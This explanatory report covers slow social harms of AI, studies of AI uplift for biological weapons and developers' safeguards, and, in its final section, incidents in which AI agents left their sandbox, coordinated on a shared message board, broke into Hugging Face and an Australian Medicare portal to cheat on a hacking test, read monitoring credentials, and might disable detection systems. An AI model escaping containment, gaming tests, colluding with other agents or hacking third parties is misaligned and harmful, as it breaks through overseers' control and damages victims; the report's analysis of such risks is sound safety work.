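A school that monitored only homework would have judged the tool a great success. The researchers saw the harm because they took the tool away and compared its users with students who had never had it. The experiment also suggests that designing the tool differently can prevent the loss, if someone looks for that loss early.

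The result has limits. The exam followed soon after the practice, so it is weak evidence of what students would have known a year later, and the chatbots used a 2023 model. People disagree about how much the lost skill is worth. An adult who always has AI available may rarely need to solve equations alone, but someone who cannot solve them will find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong.

### Attachment to chatbots

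Emotional dependence is harder to study, because the people who talk to chatbots most may have been lonely already. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and socialised less with other people.

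However, the researchers did not assign how long each participant spent with the chatbot, and every participant used it. Heavy use may have made people lonely, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or both. A stronger experiment would ask a random selection of regular users to cut down for several months and compare them with the rest.

Even a rare effect could involve many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose the definition and the detection method, and outsiders cannot check the figure without access to the conversations.

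### Why people may fail to correct a slow harm

A slow harm gives people more time to act, but they may not use it. The Grok images had identifiable victims and a known start date. A young South Korean who can't find work can't tell whether AI is the reason, and companies don't announce decisions not to hire. The total becomes visible only when someone compiles statistics, and by then people can dispute the cause, as they did with asbestos.

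Disputes over causes can last a long time even when everybody argues in good faith. The Bank of Korea's four explanations all predict fewer junior jobs in digital industries after 2022. To tell them apart, economists would need to compare companies that adopted AI at different times but were otherwise alike. Such companies become scarce as adoption spreads, and there may be none left to compare before a study is finished. Schools will have the same problem once no classes remain where students practise without AI.

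People also tend to judge the present by the recent past. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this the "shifting baseline". Each generation of scientists, he wrote, took the fish stocks of its early career as normal and measured losses from there. If a skill in the population declines by 3% a year, 46% of it will be gone after 20 years, but an official who always compares the present with five years earlier will see a fall of only about 14%.

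Meanwhile, the change may become harder to reverse. OpenAI withdrew its April update after a few days, before many people had become used to it. When it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users had been talking to the model for over a year. They protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Reversing a change in employment would take longer. If companies stop training juniors for ten years, they will have few experienced people to take over from AI systems that turn out to be unreliable, and new graduates will need time to gain that experience. Acemoglu and Lensman model this situation, in which some sectors that have adopted a technology can't switch back.

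Governments did act in time on ozone depletion, another slow harm, but they had only a few manufacturers to regulate. AI's social effects have many causes, and millions of people and businesses choose to use AI because it helps them.

### Gradual disempowerment

All the slow harms described so far leave people able to respond once they understand the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly take away that ability.

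"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests at all. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but these systems have also always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas have had to appeal to human minds to spread. People can therefore influence institutions by withholding their work, money or support.

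If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human work, companies that use it will tend to outcompete those that don't, and states will face similar pressure from rivals. People then lose bargaining power. A strike doesn't threaten a company with no workers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which often respond poorly to their populations.

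The losses can reinforce one another. Companies can use their wealth to influence the law, the law can speed up the replacement of workers, and AI-produced media can persuade voters that nothing is wrong. Voters might still be able to repair an economy that had stopped serving them, but only if the political system still responded to them. Eventually, people might be unable to regain control or even secure what they need to live. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or disobeying. It could happen in the country described earlier, whose officials approve every small step towards a disaster.

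Retired people complicate the argument because they do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have obtained generous pensions in many countries. Economic usefulness is therefore not the only source of power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and under laws that human officials enforce. If hardly anybody's work were needed, there would be no majority of workers to protect everyone else. The example still shows that people's rights can outlast their economic usefulness for decades, which leaves time to strengthen those rights.

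Critics can also point out that people might defend their interests better than they do now if everyone had an obedient AI system to advise them. A citizen could ask it to explain a proposed law or expose a dishonest official. Even then, competition remains a problem, because each company may gain by replacing its workers although people would be better off if no company did. Whether people are disempowered therefore depends largely on whether they can agree on limits and enforce them while they still have bargaining power.

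Handing over a task is also different from permanently losing control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path to permanent loss of control into stages. AI first acquires authority over important decisions, then people lose real influence, and finally they lose every realistic means of regaining it. Each stage needs its own evidence, because people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule or replace the AI system. The South Korean figures are evidence about the first stage at most. Older workers gained jobs in the same industries, which suggests that companies changed whom they hired more than they stopped needing people.

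### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights and trust. A cyberattack on the power grid might then start a collapse because citizens no longer believe official instructions and governments no longer cooperate.

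In this account, a slow decline can end in a fast final event. A government that waited for that event would have as little time to respond as it would with a decisive risk. It could reduce the danger earlier by dealing with the ordinary harms, so everyday enforcement against fraud or manipulation would also help prevent a catastrophe.

Societies repair damage, so its accumulation does not by itself lead to collapse. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year and institutions repair 20% of existing damage each year. The total will level off at 50 units, where repairs equal new damage. If institutions weaken and repair only 5% a year, it will level off at 200. A society that can withstand 100 units is safe in the first case but not in the second, even though AI adds the same damage each year. The argument that slow harms build up to collapse is therefore strongest for harms that weaken society's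 ability to repair damage, such as the loss of trustworthy information, honest courts or competent staff.

One objection is that almost any social problem could go on Kasirzadeh's list. Unless someone specifies how the harms interact, no observation could count against the theory. Societies have also survived overlapping wars, epidemics and economic crises without permanent collapse. That record is somewhat reassuring about familiar shocks, but less so about a technology that could weaken several institutions at once. The losses in Bostrom's "whimpers" would also be hard to recognise in time, and nobody has a credible estimate of how likely either path is.

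### What a trigger for slow harms would measure

An incident trigger would rarely work for these harms, because there may be no incident. A capability threshold is a poor fit too, because the same model can cause harm or not depending on how it is set up. The mathematics chatbot harmed students when it gave answers but not when it gave hints, though the underlying model was the same. A suitable trigger would be a trend among the people affected passing a level set in advance, with somebody committed to act when it does. The table gives possible examples.

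| Harm | Measure | Comparison | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer first jobs | Young people's share of new hires | A fixed period before generative AI, and industries that use little AI | Fund training in real jobs |
| Weaker learning | Marks in exams without AI | Classes that practise without it | Replace chatbots that give answers with ones that give hints |
| Emotional dependence | Loneliness and time spent with other people | Regular users randomly asked to cut down | Change features that prolong conversations |
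| Loss of control over institutions | Whether an office can overrule its AI system, and work for a week without it | The same office before it adopted AI | Keep trained staff and slow further delegation |

The fixed comparison period keeps the baseline from shifting. South Korea already has suitable figures. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* reports that young people made up an average of 36.9% of new hires in 2014–2019 and 29.3% in 2024–2026, while most of the main employment indicators changed little. If the government had promised to act after a sustained fall of five percentage points, it would have had to act by now, though an official who watched only the headline unemployment rate might have seen no reason to.

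A trigger also has to filter out short-term noise. The Asia Business Daily's *190,000 Youth Jobs Lost... Half from 'High AI Exposure' Sectors* reports that two sectors that use a lot of AI accounted for 65.6% of the fall in youth jobs in February, 33.1% in March and 51.3% in July. A rule based on a single month's figure could start a programme in February and cancel it in March. An average over a year or two would be steadier but would delay the response by about as long.

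The more a policy would sacrifice, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Training placements would help young South Koreans whether they lost their jobs because of AI or because the hiring boom ended, so the government need not settle the cause first. The Bank of Korea similarly recommends subsidies for training and experience instead of payments for each person hired. Banning companies from automating junior work would need much better evidence, since it would give up real benefits and might not bring the jobs back.

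The harm in the last row of the table needs the earliest trigger because it would weaken the institutions that have to respond. A government could require important offices to practise working without AI regularly, as hospitals test their generators. An office that failed would know it had become dependent and could retrain its staff while it still employed people who remembered how to do the work. Counting how often officials overrule the AI system would be less reliable. Officials could meet a target by rejecting a few harmless recommendations, and a low count might only mean the recommendations were good.

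## Controlled experiments: biological weapons

Officials can track a slow harm by comparing this year's figures with an earlier baseline. They have far less time in a pandemic, because infections multiply before anyone knows the disease exists.

Suppose someone releases a new virus that infects ten people at first, and the number of infections then doubles every five days. If doctors need 45 days to recognise the disease, the number will have doubled nine times, to about 5,100. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising such a threat. Regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome.

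The table shows how many people would have caught the virus by the day a 100-day vaccine was ready.

| Time to recognise the disease | Infections by then | 100 days later, if they still double every 5 days | 100 days later, if people slow this to every 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 5,120 | 5.4 billion | 164,000 |
| 30 days | 640 | 671 million | 20,500 |
| 15 days | 80 | 84 million | 2,600 |

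The 5.4 billion in the top row is about two thirds of the world's population. A real epidemic would slow before then, as people avoided one another and fewer could still catch the virus, but the vaccine would still come after most of the deaths. Recognising the disease 15 days sooner divides the total by eight, while slowing the spread divides it by more than 30,000. The 100-day goal helps most when people slow the spread. With recognition after 45 days and doubling every 20 days, a vaccine that took 326 days would arrive after about 400 million infections instead of 164,000.

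A fast response can save many people, but it depends on whole populations changing how they live for months. Nobody can recall a virus from the people who carry it, and a single release may be enough to start an epidemic.

This reasoning applies only to contagious agents. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person and toxins never do, so an attack with them can harm only the people the released material reaches. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001 and made 17 others ill. Doctors gave antibiotics to thousands more who might have breathed it in, and the outbreak ended there. A larger attack could still be terrible, but the harm would be limited by how much material the attacker could make and spread. The harm from a contagious agent is limited only by the number of people who can catch it. Companies' thresholds mostly group contagious and non-contagious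 agents together, although a policy based on how much harm a single failure could cause would separate them.

### Tests against virologists

There is no known biological attack in which AI helped the attacker, so researchers have no wreckage to examine. They run experiments instead.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Test-takers must pick out every true statement from a list to get a question right. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question in their own specialities and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. They got only about 21% right. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

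Newer models do even better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 of them. On the virology test, Beam tied for third place at 52% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which comes from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. On a companion test about pathogens that infect humans, every model scored between 48% and 61%, against 31% for experts, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other.

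These scores do not show that a model could guide someone to a weapon, but they are no longer low enough to rule it out. The tests also barely distinguish one leading model from another.

A model's knowledge is also of little use to a novice who cannot extract it. Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave people with little biology training a range of difficult tasks on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

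With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, they beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

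The multiplier makes the change in ability sound larger than it was. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Experts also get most of these questions wrong, however, so a low score does not mean that the help was trivial. The more serious limits are that ten people supplied most of the written answers and that the study required no laboratory work.

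### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report an experiment in which novices had to do the laboratory work themselves. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

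The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours on general AI use. They were given goals and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

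| Share who completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

AI did not help on the main measure, but so few people in either group succeeded that two more successes among the AI users would have put them ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that with success rates this low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

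Other measures favoured AI. About 69% of participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without it, and those with AI did it about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably give a modest benefit and are unlikely to give a very large one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold benefit.

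The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was also harder in some ways. Participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could practise for a year. Most were also inexperienced with AI, so 40% of the AI users never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

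Zhang and colleagues gave their novices largely the same generation of models as the other study used, so better models can't explain why AI helped a lot with computer-based tasks but little with lab work. Many people attributed the difference to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that this was only part of the answer. With colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, the researchers reexamined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. For the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 of the AI users as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so poor manual skill seemed to be the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had settled on a plan that could have worked. The models had often given wrong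 advice on this decision, which requires no manual skill.

Of the 29 people who started from a sound plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who attempted the task had started from a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right plan may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, but only a new trial can show whether better advice leads to more successes.

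Evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that the trial understates how much AI can help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 advanced systems. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Writing a plan is still easier than carrying it out, as the Active Site participants found.

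Even without AI, inexperience may be a weaker barrier than it looks. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against treating it as a security strategy, because some forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a skill thought to require a mentor, but fewer than one in ten completed all three tasks.

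Machines may eventually do the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still built, stocked and repaired it, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous. The owner of such a laboratory could also check customers and refuse orders, a safeguard that is missing when a novice works at their own bench.

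### Safeguards without proof

The results of the Active Site trial came out in February 2026, long after Anthropic and OpenAI had decided to act without them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's policy at the time required these safeguards for any model that had crossed a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 fell in the second category. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company did not claim to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

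As a safeguard against misuse, Anthropic used separate AI filters to check what users asked and what the model answered, and to block a narrow class of material about weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for ways past the filters. To prevent theft of the weights, it combined more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives staff more time to notice and stop a theft.

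OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat it as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. Seven biosecurity experts rated the model's answers as close to expert level, but found errors that could set someone with moderate experience back by months. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the model scored below the typical scientist with a doctorate.

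OpenAI based its decision mainly on the trend across models. Its previous models had already been on the verge of the High rating, and each improvement looked minor on its own, but enough of them would eventually bring a model to that rating. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed to Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards without waiting for definitive evidence.

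Both companies reversed the burden of proof in a first-appearance trigger by requiring safeguards until someone showed that the model lacked the dangerous ability. The less certain the test results are, the earlier the safeguards may start. If a test can estimate a model's abilities only to within six months of progress, the safeguards may apply up to six months before the model becomes dangerous.

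This acts as an early-warning trigger, but not a dependable one. Nobody chose the size of the margin, which depends on how imprecise the tests are. The rule also stops giving any warning once it applies to every model. OpenAI was still treating the models it released in August 2026 as High in biology. That rating gives no warning of the next, more serious danger, a model that helps experts develop new pathogens, so developers need separate tests for it.

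An earlier forecast had been a more useful warning. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on the safeguards before any of its models needed them. When it tested the model before Opus 4, it concluded that the stronger protections were unnecessary but that models in the near future might need them. If it had started only when it could no longer rule out the danger, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it with weaker protection. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), estimates that such filters took teams of engineers months to develop, and argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

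Given how much harm a single contagious release could do, it was reasonable for the companies to act early even if the alarm was false. The trial can be read as evidence that they acted too soon, since the models of that summer gave novices little help, but the drawbacks were moderate. The filters need extra computing and sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, but the companies could loosen them if later evidence was reassuring. The companies also learned how to run the filters before the models improved.

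Waiting for the trial would have been the greater mistake, whatever its result. It took four people working full time for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. METR's essay proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. A company might then discover that it had been running a model with weak safeguards for months. The essay accepts this only where the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the company can still tighten the safeguards, which excludes models whose weights are public.

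### Whether small misuse comes first

A critic of OpenAI's revised framework argued in April 2025 that less precaution is needed than this suggests. On this view, small-scale misuse of a model will probably come before large-scale misuse, people will notice it, and the company can then withdraw access. The critic applied the argument to both biology and hacking, but only for models that stay on their developer's computers.

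The argument is sound for harms that happen often. Suppose that one AI-assisted fraud in 10,000 does severe damage, and that investigators trace one in ten of the ordinary ones back to a model. The chance that they trace an ordinary case before the first severe one is about 99.9%. Now suppose that 10% of serious attempts to make a biological weapon with AI cause a pandemic, 30% cause a smaller incident that investigators trace, and the rest fail unnoticed. The chance that investigators trace a smaller incident before the first pandemic is 30 in 40, or 75%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate that the argument requires traceable small cases to vastly outnumber disasters.

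Biological attacks are so rare that there are few small cases of any kind to learn from. AI could go through many generations in a decade without an attack, and the next attacker might then start with a far more capable model, with no earlier misuse of a weaker one to serve as a warning.

Investigators have also failed to recognise small cases of misuse when they occurred, so those cases gave no warning. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials at first blamed careless food handlers, and the truth emerged only a year later, when the commune's leader accused his former aides. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, and the police learned of the anthrax only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

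The critic's argument is more convincing if it is about detecting preparation, because a company can search its users' conversations long before anyone has made a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of the cases involved advanced biological research that could aid weapons development, and that Anthropic banned the accounts.

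None of the five cases was an attack, and some of the users may have had a legitimate purpose. But McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that they had evaded the controls that keep people in certain regions from using Claude, and had disguised what their research was for. It is encouraging that Anthropic found them anyway, but the company cannot count the users who disguised their work well enough to avoid detection. Banning a user also cannot take back the answers that user has already saved.

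Monitoring of this kind is really prevention before first occurrence, because it stops someone who has not yet harmed anyone.

The argument doesn't work for downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, because no company can search the conversations or withdraw the model after a small incident. It therefore depends on the critic's restriction to models that stay on their developer's computers. Even for those models, the argument holds for any given ability only until downloadable models catch up, which they soon do.

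### A flaw in DNA screening

Researchers can sometimes find a weakness before an attacker does. The software that screens orders for synthetic DNA checks whether they resemble listed dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools can produce a protein that might do the same thing as a known one but has a different sequence.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening would miss such designs. They used a publicly available AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of toxins and other dangerous proteins, according to heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. They submitted the variants to four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through.

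The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been dangerous. They still treated the result as a security flaw, and worked with the industry to write and distribute improved software before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025. GlobalSpec reports that the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

No attack had revealed the flaw, so a rule of acting only after an incident would have left it unrepaired. Testing only the AI models might also have missed it, because the flaw was in the screening software that the models' designs had to get past. Early action was much easier because, as with the ozone-depleting gases, there were few parties to persuade. The few companies that ran the screening systems were willing to cooperate, and the repair required only new software.

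The repair is incomplete. About 3% of the most dangerous sequences still got through, and screening does not stop a customer who can buy from a company that does not screen. The updated software also still relies on comparisons with proteins known to be harmful. An outside expert commenting for the Science Media Centre welcomed the early discovery but expected a harder problem later, when someone designs a harmful protein that resembles none of the known ones.

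## Case reports: AI agents that acted outside their limits

AI agents, unlike biological weapons, already provide real cases to study. Some have broken into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. The fullest record is of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI has published a timestamped log that shows how long each step of the response took.

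### Sixty days of warning

According to OpenAI, an agent in training that needed a missing file on 12 May left a note on a shared internal service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The agents were supposed to work separately. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission. In July, agents with a similar message board broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

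| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for others | 60 before |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and shuts down the shared service | 6 before |
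| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | 4 before |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud service | 2 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | The break-in ends | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 after |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 9 after |
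| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 after |

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May a team noticed the behaviour, but the people in charge of handling incidents did not learn of its significance. On 27 June staff traced an alert to agents taking the hacking test and decided the test could continue. By 5 July the agents had overloaded the shared service and gained administrator access to it. Responders closed the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. These repairs had not changed the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and early the next day agents were on the internet again.

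Tracing the cause took days even after the attack was public. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had broken in, but did not know whose they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. It realized that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored elsewhere. The European Union's five-day limit for reporting such a breach would not have made this faster, because it would have started only when OpenAI learned of its agents' role, nine days after the break-in.

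The agents worked much faster than the people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they took about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. They had shared working credentials on their message board within 26 minutes of Hugging Face's servers first leaking internal data.

### What people could repair

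The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. However, nobody can take back the copied code and data, and the agents had put some of the private data where anyone could download it.

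The damage stayed small largely because the agents were trying to get their test answers accepted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the incident none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to make it acceptable. None of this raised their scores. The agents had enough access to alter some of Hugging Face's systems, and an attacker who wanted to do harm could have used that access to cause much more damage.

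Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. When the company asked leading models to analyse the attack records, their filters blocked the requests because the records contained many real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Downloadable weights make misuse harder to stop, but in this case they helped Hugging Face recover.

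### A test that caused the harm

No release rule applied to this incident. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running in an internal test without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company widely uses a model rated High for cyberattack internally, but only a small number of staff used the prototype. The strictest rules begin at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not rated either model Critical. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the attack as a sign that the company's models had already reached that level. If they were right, the evidence that a model had reached the Critical level was the kind of harm that the rules for that level are meant to prevent.

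First-appearance triggers have a weakness here that better test scores cannot fix, because someone has to run the test before the safeguards are in place. A test of biological knowledge is fairly safe if the model only answers questions, but a hacking test gives the model tools and a target. OpenAI had also reduced the restrictions to measure the most its models could do. Developers therefore have to contain such a test based on what the model might be able to do, before they know the result.

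Some safeguards would not have spoiled the measurement. A filter that blocks hacking requests makes a hacking test useless, but a monitor that only alerts staff leaves the score unchanged. OpenAI used monitors of this kind, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, on much of its other work but had not connected them to these tests.

### OpenAI's response

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI said it was reacting both to Hugging Face and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattack.

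The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

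An hour is much faster than the response on July 19, when responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. But if the first alert had come only when the agents broke into Hugging Face, an hour would still have been too long, because they needed only 26 minutes to get working credentials there. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day earlier, when agents were misbehaving but had not yet reached Hugging Face. The new procedure can therefore prevent this kind of harm only if the agents do something the monitors detect before the break-in.

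OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the incident. In a later experiment, its models' tendency to break into outside systems during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the commercial version's instructions and software. These findings don't show that the safeguards would have prevented the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven agents attacking, and one agent's discovery had been enough for hundreds to follow within hours.

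With so few agents inclined to misbehave, the message board might never have grown, and a separate reviewing model could have blocked the actions it flagged. The attack would then probably have failed. But OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what these agents had done, so the monitors may do worse against behaviour nobody has seen.

### Other incidents that summer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached both public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The government heard about it in September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also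 have been compromised. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruder within days. A victim that does not detect an intrusion itself must wait for the developer to discover it and report it, and until then cannot replace a stolen password or warn anyone whose data has leaked.

The UK AI Security Institute also recorded unsanctioned actions in its own hacking tests in July. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a real software project. Axios also reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests.

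These cases are hard to blame on one careless company or one badly trained model. They can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without incident, and because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases than one that doesn't.

### From a break-in to a permanent loss of control

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. A company would lose control for good only if it could not switch its agents off. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has said this might happen if agents earned money, bought their own computing power and spread across networks. They might also stay inside the company and disable the systems meant to find them.

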